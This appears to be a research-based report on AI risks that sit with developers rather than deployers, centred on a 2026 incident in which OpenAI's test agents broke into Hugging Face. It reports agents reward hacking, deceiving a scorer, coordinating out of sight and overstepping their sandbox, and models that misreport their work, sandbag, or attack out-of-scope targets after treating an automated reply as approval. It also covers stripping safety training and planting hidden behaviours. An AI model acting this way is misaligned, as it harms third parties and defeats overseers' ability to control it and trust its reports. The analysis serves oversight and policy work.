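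The first signs of trouble appeared two months before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI, Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*) and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
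| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents cause an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
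| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alarm about the agents' activity in OpenAI's own network prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem earlier, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know what another team had noticed in May. OpenAI finally traced the attack because the agents had also broken into part of its own network.

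Hugging Face suffered most of the harm outside OpenAI. According to Axios, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Other agents got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account at another service. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

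No deployer's controls could have prevented any of this, because Internal Model 1 had no deployers. Hugging Face was not using the model and could rely only on ordinary network security, as hospitals do when criminals use AI to attack them.

The agents' abilities, weak safeguards and a motive to cheat explain much of what went wrong. The agents could find security flaws that nobody had reported, the sandbox had gaps, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a reward by a route the designers did not intend, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded it.

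METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The scorer OpenAI used did not make the check the agents were trying to get round, and OpenAI says the effort gained them nothing.

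About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some others refused, and one called the activity clearly unethical in its written reasoning. Agents with the same training can therefore behave differently in the same situation, so good behavior in a few tests provides less assurance that other agents will behave well.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, though Hugging Face published its own technical account in July. METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request and using about 1,300 transcripts it supplied. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not released the exact instructions it gave the agents. These would help outsiders judge how far the agents departed from their task.

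Some critics also thought OpenAI was advertising. OpenAI (2026) titled its first announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it a PR announcement first and an apology second. A developer may well benefit from a reputation for powerful models, so it is sensible to treat its claims about their abilities with caution. But the later report also contains admissions that would be bad advertising, including that an alarm in June was ignored.

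### Other incidents, and how much they prove

Soon after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "an unprecedented incident". According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed within about a week that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release.

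These cases show that such accidents happen at more than one company, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests and training runs the companies carried out and how carefully they checked each one. Several disclosures came in one summer, probably because models had become capable enough to break out and because companies searched their records after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' attack until after the victim had announced it, so other incidents may also have been missed.

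The OpenAI and Anthropic cases also come from security tests. A model told to attack a practice target, with its safeguards reduced, is more likely to attack a real one than a model editing a spreadsheet is, so such attacks could be much rarer in everyday internal use.

Severity is equally hard to judge. In the Hugging Face case, the agents took some private data and caused a great deal of repair work, but the reports mention no injuries. The agents went to Hugging Face because they were looking for information about their test, and the damage might have been worse if they had looked for it on a hospital's network. But agents trying to pass a test had no reason to cause as much harm as they could, and their success does not show that a model would try to seize power.

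All of these cases belong to METR's third route, in which an agent does something nobody intended. We can learn almost nothing from them about theft or employees who misuse a model.

### Whether the developer is just another deployer

One could object that OpenAI was simply using its own model, so the incident was a failure of controls at the point of use. The remedy would then be for developers to follow the same rules as everyone else.

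OpenAI's findings partly support this. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. Adding the standard instructions and software from its public chatbot could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its customer safeguards on records of the attack, and they flagged many of the dangerous actions. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

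These estimates benefit from hindsight because they are based on the version of the monitoring that OpenAI was using in August, when its researchers already knew what to look for. An alarm is also of little use unless someone acts on it, and in June staff received one and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alarms unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

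Safeguards that make attempted break-ins a hundred times rarer may still not be enough if a developer runs many tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they reduce the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000. If the runs are independent, a developer that carries out 10,000 still has about a 63% chance of at least one attempt.

Developers also can't always use the safeguards that apply to customers, because a test of the worst a model can do will underestimate the harm it could do if safeguards hold it back. This is a good reason to remove trained refusals during a test, but the monitoring can stay on, because a developer can watch an agent, isolate it from the internet and stop it without making it less capable.

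The objection is largely right about the kind of control that was missing, but that does not make the risk the deployers' responsibility. Only OpenAI could have applied those controls, and a rule for organisations that use someone else's model would not have covered OpenAI. A rule about "use" could cover these events only if it included a developer's own tests. It would probably have to include training as well, since agents were communicating without permission during training runs in May, before the security test began.

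Some of the risk remains even when no one is using a model. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, which restricts access to the model but does not delete the weights. Filters and human approval do not affect how well the company guards them.

### Whether delaying release makes things worse

Another objection is that cautious rules about public release could increase the danger inside companies. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that developers should not delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

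When a company uses an AI model to automate its research, the model helps build a more capable successor, and its goals may shape the successor's. If the first model has the wrong goals, or serves only a few people, the successor may inherit the problem before any test for public release. By then the successor may be able to fool the test, and competition may push the company to release it anyway. The delay before release also keeps the public from seeing how capable AI has become, and leaves outside researchers and people who defend computer networks with older models.

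The faster the company is improving, the further a delay leaves the public behind. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the calculation by Stix and colleagues, a six-month delay leaves the public behind by a factor of about 1.7. At nine times a year, the factor is three. These figures cover only efficiency, but a waiting period that seems modest today could matter far more once AI does much of the research.

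The post acknowledges that delaying release of the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also lets competitors use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, and is "far from confident" about whether rules that delay release do more harm than good.

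The disagreement with METR is limited, since both sides think a test just before public release comes too late to address the risks inside a company. METR would keep that test and add earlier ones. A test before internal use would not widen the gap between internal and public models in the way a pre-release test does, because it would delay the internal model too. Such tests are possible, since Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff began to use it, according to Delaney and colleagues. However, a day is a short time to examine a model of that kind.

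The objection is therefore strongest against rules that apply only to public release, and weaker against testing in general. Several current laws also cover internal use to some degree. The gap may also grow without any rules, because a company whose best model speeds up its research has a commercial reason to keep that model to itself. No regulator was holding back Internal Model 1. OpenAI never meant to release it, so a rule about public release would not have applied.

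## Risks from stolen, copied and openly released models

OpenAI's quarantine of Internal Model 1 protects other people only as long as nobody else gets a copy of the weights. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw that copy.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference between hosted and openly released models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which solved the problem for all users of the service. In August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which later had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical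 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI could not undo that release in the same way.

Some users want their own copy of a model because no host can change it. If the bank ran a downloaded model, a host could not shift its lending recommendations by updating the model overnight.

### Theft and distillation

Outsiders can obtain a model's abilities in three main ways: by stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation), or by using weights the developer has published.

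| | Theft | Distillation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other party gets | The weights | Answers, which it uses to train a different model | The weights |
| What the developer knows | Possibly nothing | That some accounts behave oddly | That people have copies, but not what they do with them |
| What it could do beforehand | Guard the weights | Limit and monitor accounts | Test the model, or decide not to publish |
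| What it can do afterwards | Very little | Close the accounts, but not affect the new model | Publish a corrected version |

A thief may get more than a customer ever could. Someone who stole a helpful-only version, for instance, would have no refusals to remove.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it is meant to stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 stops those states' highest-priority operations.

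Outsiders cannot easily tell which security level a developer has reached. A developer with no known thefts may have excellent defences, or it may have failed to notice a theft. Publishing details of the defences would help outsiders judge them, but it would also help thieves.

The Hugging Face incident gives some indication of how well developers could protect their models from theft in 2026. The agents also read secrets stored inside OpenAI, and the company was slow to trace the attack to them. The agents started on OpenAI's own computers, so their success doesn't show that an outsider could have got as far. Reading secrets is also easier than removing a very large file unnoticed. But a dishonest employee would also start on the company's own computers, so it would be unwise to assume that every leading developer could stop one, let alone a determined state.

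Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. A competitor can do the same without permission, and without breaking into the developer's systems, by sending the hosted model many questions and saving the answers to train on. The new model has its own weights, and the original developer's filters and account bans don't apply to it.

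When a developer accuses a competitor of training on its model's answers, its main evidence is its own logs. These can show that a group of accounts sent huge numbers of similar questions in breach of the terms of service, but not what the competitor did with the answers or how much they improved its model. The accuser has a commercial interest in the claim, and outsiders usually can't inspect the logs.

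British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. If Moonshot used answers from a service that blocks requests to attack software, its model would have seen few examples of such attacks. But doing less training on these tasks could produce the same gap, so the test results don't show whether Moonshot used distillation.

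Distillation also doesn't always work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking by training it on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, but its scores did not improve. The researchers had only a few hundred practice problems, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of general training, so a competitor with millions of answers might do better.

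### Safeguards on a copy

A copy of a model doesn't come with the host's filters, and removing its trained refusals can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Training a model on ordinary data sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own records could therefore end up with a less safe model.

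Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. That person can upload the altered model, and people with no technical knowledge can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Altered open-weight image models have reportedly become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest evidence so far of severe harm from open weights. It is an upstream risk for nearly everyone, but it doesn't depend on the most capable models, so rules that cover only frontier models might miss it.

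### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

People can alter an open-weight model after its release, so tests of only the released version are a poor guide to the harm it could do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made a version of the model that was as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and tested that version.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

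They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI's released version scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would not have shown what the model could do. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

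The altered model beat o3 by one percentage point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser.

The training on hacking raised gpt-oss's scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on software running on their own computer, but would probably attract attention on someone else's network.

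OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss whose weights OpenAI published.

OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result, but it deserves credit for giving the imagined attacker its own training methods. It did not give the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably underestimates what people could already do with them and overestimates what gpt-oss added. The tests may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the training data was limited and the software around the model was simple.

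The result applies to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the data from several biology-related collections, but it made no clear difference. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

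O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed such material much more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program searched the training documents for terms that often appear in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or about 8% of pre-training documents. A gentler version used a small AI model in the later part of training to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

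To avoid spreading dangerous information, the researchers tested the models with questions that were related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas protections that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one such protection but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, so filtering should also survive the ordinary adaptations a hospital might make.

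The filter did not stop models from answering well when they were given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Another protection made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the protections tested withstood an attacker who supplied them and also trained the model further.

An AI agent with a search engine could find passages of this kind by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search engine directly, so the model would add little. That is plausible for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, in which someone has to know what to look for and how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than beginners and suspect that the same is true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

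Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, perhaps because being abusive requires no precise information. Filtering is difficult in computer security because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to a defender.

The protection may not achieve much in practice. The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

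Only the developer can use this method, and only before or during training. A bank or hospital receives weights that already contain whatever the model has learned, and researchers have found such knowledge hard to remove. A developer that changed its mind later would have to retrain the model from scratch.

The filter also keeps information from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that hosts the model can make up for this by giving trusted users a database of the missing papers, which the model can read and use. With an open release, the developer has no comparable way to restrict the database to trusted users.

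### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer can control a dangerous ability through its hosted service only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Estimates of how long this takes have generally fallen. The research institute Epoch AI put the gap in 2024 at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A later Epoch AI estimate was six months to a year (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

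The gap is smaller for computer security. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

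AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the end of 2025, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a gap of four to seven months between the best open and closed models means that the closed ones can handle tasks about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. If progress has sped up since then, the same gap in months represents a larger difference in ability.

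An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest stages of a test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading closed models may therefore keep a longer lead in the most difficult attacks. But according to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without refusing, so nobody had to remove its safeguards for the attacks it was capable of.

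Suppose a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems and offers it only to selected customers. If the AISI estimate holds, defenders have several months from that release to find and fix flaws before a comparable open model appears. Some systems will still be vulnerable by then, as with the Java flaw. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models are much cheaper to run, so more attackers could afford to use one heavily.

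The short gap between closed and open models also limits how long guarding weights can help. If open models are five months behind, perfect security protects a given ability for about five months, because after that anyone can download a model that has it. That delay may still matter a great deal if the ability is dangerous enough, and the gap could widen again if the companies that now publish their best models stop doing so.

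### Benefits of open weights and the marginal-risk argument

A short gap also lets many people use models close to the frontier without depending on a few companies. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, and Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek R1's release made independent research possible on a model near the frontier. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run an open model on their own machines and so respond to an attack without relying on an outside provider.

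Open models also increase competition and give poorer countries more say in how people develop and use AI. These benefits are hard to measure, but they aren't necessarily small. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, and they rely partly on research into open-source software.

Supporters of open release often argue that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or an existing open model, withholding the new one will hardly slow him down and will deprive researchers and small companies of something useful. OpenAI used this reasoning as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss. In 2024, the US government agency NTIA likewise concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though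 Toh and Jain note that it also recommended monitoring the risks as models improved.

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the choice of comparison. A closed model may be just as capable, but its host can refuse requests and close accounts, so a copy without safeguards offers criminals something new. Another open model is a fairer comparison if testers give it the same extra training and tools. Zhang points out that such shared baselines are often hard to establish.

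Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model raises the risk of some disaster by 5% over the previous one. Each increase is small, but after 14 releases the risk has almost doubled, since 1.05¹⁴ is about 1.98. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could do so by setting a level of danger above which it won't publish weights, even if a competitor already has.

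If a competitor has published an equally dangerous model, holding back under that rule may achieve little except to move users to the competitor. A fixed limit is therefore easiest to justify when several developers accept it, but Özcan and colleagues find no common standard. One company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Supporters also say that open models help defenders more than attackers because many more people want to protect computer systems than to break into them. Zhang doubts this because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them and can't risk using an unreliable tool in an important system. Early polling suggests that many experts expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. But defenders can test their software before attackers see it, so the balance probably depends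 on how quickly organisations install fixes. The balance may differ in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

### What developers and hosting platforms can still do

Developers can release a model in stages rather than keeping it closed or publishing it to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled conditions. Z.AI then made it available to more people through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

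Staged release gives a developer time to notice unexpected uses while it can still change the safeguards or cancel the release. It also gives defenders some warning. But the final stage is as irreversible as an immediate release, so the delay helps only if the developer is willing to act on what it learns. Z.AI depends on open releases for much of its reputation, yet its framework recommends suspending them when a model crosses certain danger levels. The framework also says that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the developer can't add controls after release.

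A developer can also limit downloads to people it has approved. This keeps many of the benefits for researchers, but each recipient could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. As an illustration, if 500 recipients each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the model, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. The risk grows with the number of recipients, so gated downloads work best with small groups. Letting researchers study the model on the developer's own computers avoids this problem.

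Some technical methods would let people use part of a model without getting all of it. A developer could keep some of the weights on its own servers, but this would slow the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie the model to particular hardware or encrypt it. Casper and colleagues report that practical encryption of this kind works only for models with tens of millions of weights, whereas even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* have billions.

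Once a model is public, the websites that distribute it have more influence over it than its developer does. Platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can remove altered models, check the identity of users and require information about how a model was made. Hugging Face has trouble finding all the models that break its rules, partly because there are so many and testing each one takes computing power. People who alter a model and upload it again don't always keep the original restrictions on its use. People can also share a model privately or through another website.

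Licences are weak protection for similar reasons. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Researchers are developing hidden marks that would identify a model even after someone has altered it. These marks could help investigators trace a harmful model to its source, but they don't prevent the harm, and a skilled user can remove them.

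The size of the largest open models offers some protection for now. They need expensive hardware, so many people who want to run or retrain one have to rent computing power from cloud companies, which can check who their customers are and stop serving those they catch misusing a model. These measures would do little against a state or a wealthy criminal group with its own chips, and such groups are also the most capable of retraining a model to do harm.

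## Dangerous tendencies a deployer cannot detect

If training has left a hosted model with a harmful tendency, the model can harm people who use it properly, even when nobody has stolen its weights. A tendency is what a model is inclined to do in a given situation. Testers measure it differently from a capability, which is what the model can do.

The British institute AISI has tested OpenAI's recent models for both. To measure capability, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted route in, and told each model to take control of the research department's computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Because AISI had asked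 for the break-in, the test doesn't show how often these models would attempt one unasked. To measure that, testers have to give a model some other job, leave it a chance to misbehave, and count how often it does.

One success is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but a tendency is a rate, and it can change with the instructions, the tools and whether the model suspects it is being tested. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such runs, but they learn much less about how it behaves on other kinds of task.

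The danger depends on both a model's capabilities and its tendency to exceed its instructions. An agent that ignores its instructions will do limited damage if it can't navigate a network, but even a slight tendency to exceed instructions matters in a model that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore treats criminals using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions as separate risks. Unauthorised actions need not involve a hidden goal. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed unauthorised behaviour by one agent it tested to the agent's persistence in pursuing its existing objective.

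### The argument from access

The case for treating some tendencies as upstream risks has four steps.

1. Some harmful tendencies form during training.
2. Finding them takes access to the weights, the training records or tests on a large scale.
3. Deployers lack that access.
4. Deployers therefore cannot be the main check on these tendencies.

There is good evidence that training can give a model a dangerous tendency. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded the kind of cheating its agents attempted in the Hugging Face incident. People can also plant a tendency on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone adds malicious text to the training data, perhaps without the developer's knowledge, so that a later event makes the model malfunction or work against its users.

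The second step is too broad, because a user may catch an agent on the first day if it lies about something the user can check. The step is more plausible for tendencies that are rare, appear only in particular conditions, or produce work that looks normal.

Rare tendencies are easier to detect across a large number of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in 10,000. A customer that gives it 2,000 tasks a year has about an 18% chance of encountering the problem that year, and would then have to recognise it. In 54,000 simulated tasks, the chance of at least one case is over 99%, provided they bring out the tendency as often as real tasks do.

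The third step holds for customers of a hosted model. A deployer that downloads a model can study its weights but rarely its training data.

Even if all this is right, the conclusion concerns only deployers. Developers may be poor at finding these tendencies too.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can test how much access matters by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and they trained it further to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective.

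The result is encouraging for audits, but a test with four teams can show very little about how much access auditors need. Suppose three teams get the weights and training data, the fourth gets only a chat window, and only the fourth fails. If one team was going to fail anyway, through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one with the chat window. The organiser can't repeat the test with the same people, because they now know the answer. Any result would also apply to only one model with one planted fault.

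Another audit in 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests when they could see only the models' inputs and outputs.

To run more audits, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator. They made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Sheshadri's team then trained every version not to disclose its hidden behaviour.

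The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with only an ordinary chat window, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual roles of user and assistant. In that format, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

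Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity, which require the weights, did worse than this. On the versions trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than the chat window alone. Access to the weights therefore seems to matter less than the second step of the argument implies. Questioning the model in bulk and in formats that an ordinary customer may not have helped most.

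The investigator also missed clues. One tool pointed to the formatting of programming-contest problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to impossible coding tasks, but the investigator kept asking general questions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one. A deployer might therefore be quite good at checking for a tendency once somebody has described it.

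These success rates are probably higher than a deployer could expect, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that emerge from ordinary training. But a more capable investigator would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect improved tools to help too.

Outsiders are testing more than they used to. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model, o3, better aligned than its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In July 2026, AISI reported that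 every model it tested had tried to cheat at least occasionally on its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI reads the transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it can't be certain.

It is harder to say whether outsiders have become better at finding a tendency that a model hides well. The audits by people and by AI investigators had different rules, so the success of three out of four human teams cannot be compared with the AI investigators' 58%. The average success rate on the most difficult group of AuditBench models was only 22.2%. Outsiders also have uneven access to models. Souly and colleagues, who work for a government institute, could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, and a typical customer will probably see less.

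### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

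The fault may be a by-product of something customers want. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. A customer trying the model might simply have been pleased that it gave up less often, and the model's inaccurate reports would have made the overstepping harder to notice.

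OpenAI found the problem before any deployer had the model and gave up a planned product launch as a result, which makes the finding more credible than a favourable one would be. But OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's own summary of the tests, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

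### AISI's simulated attacks

Also on 28 September, AISI published a test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task. AISI ran the test before the model's release, in a simulation that could not affect real systems, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. AISI was testing for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

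Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

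The model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval step might have stopped some of the attacks, but only if a person had read the requests and refused them.

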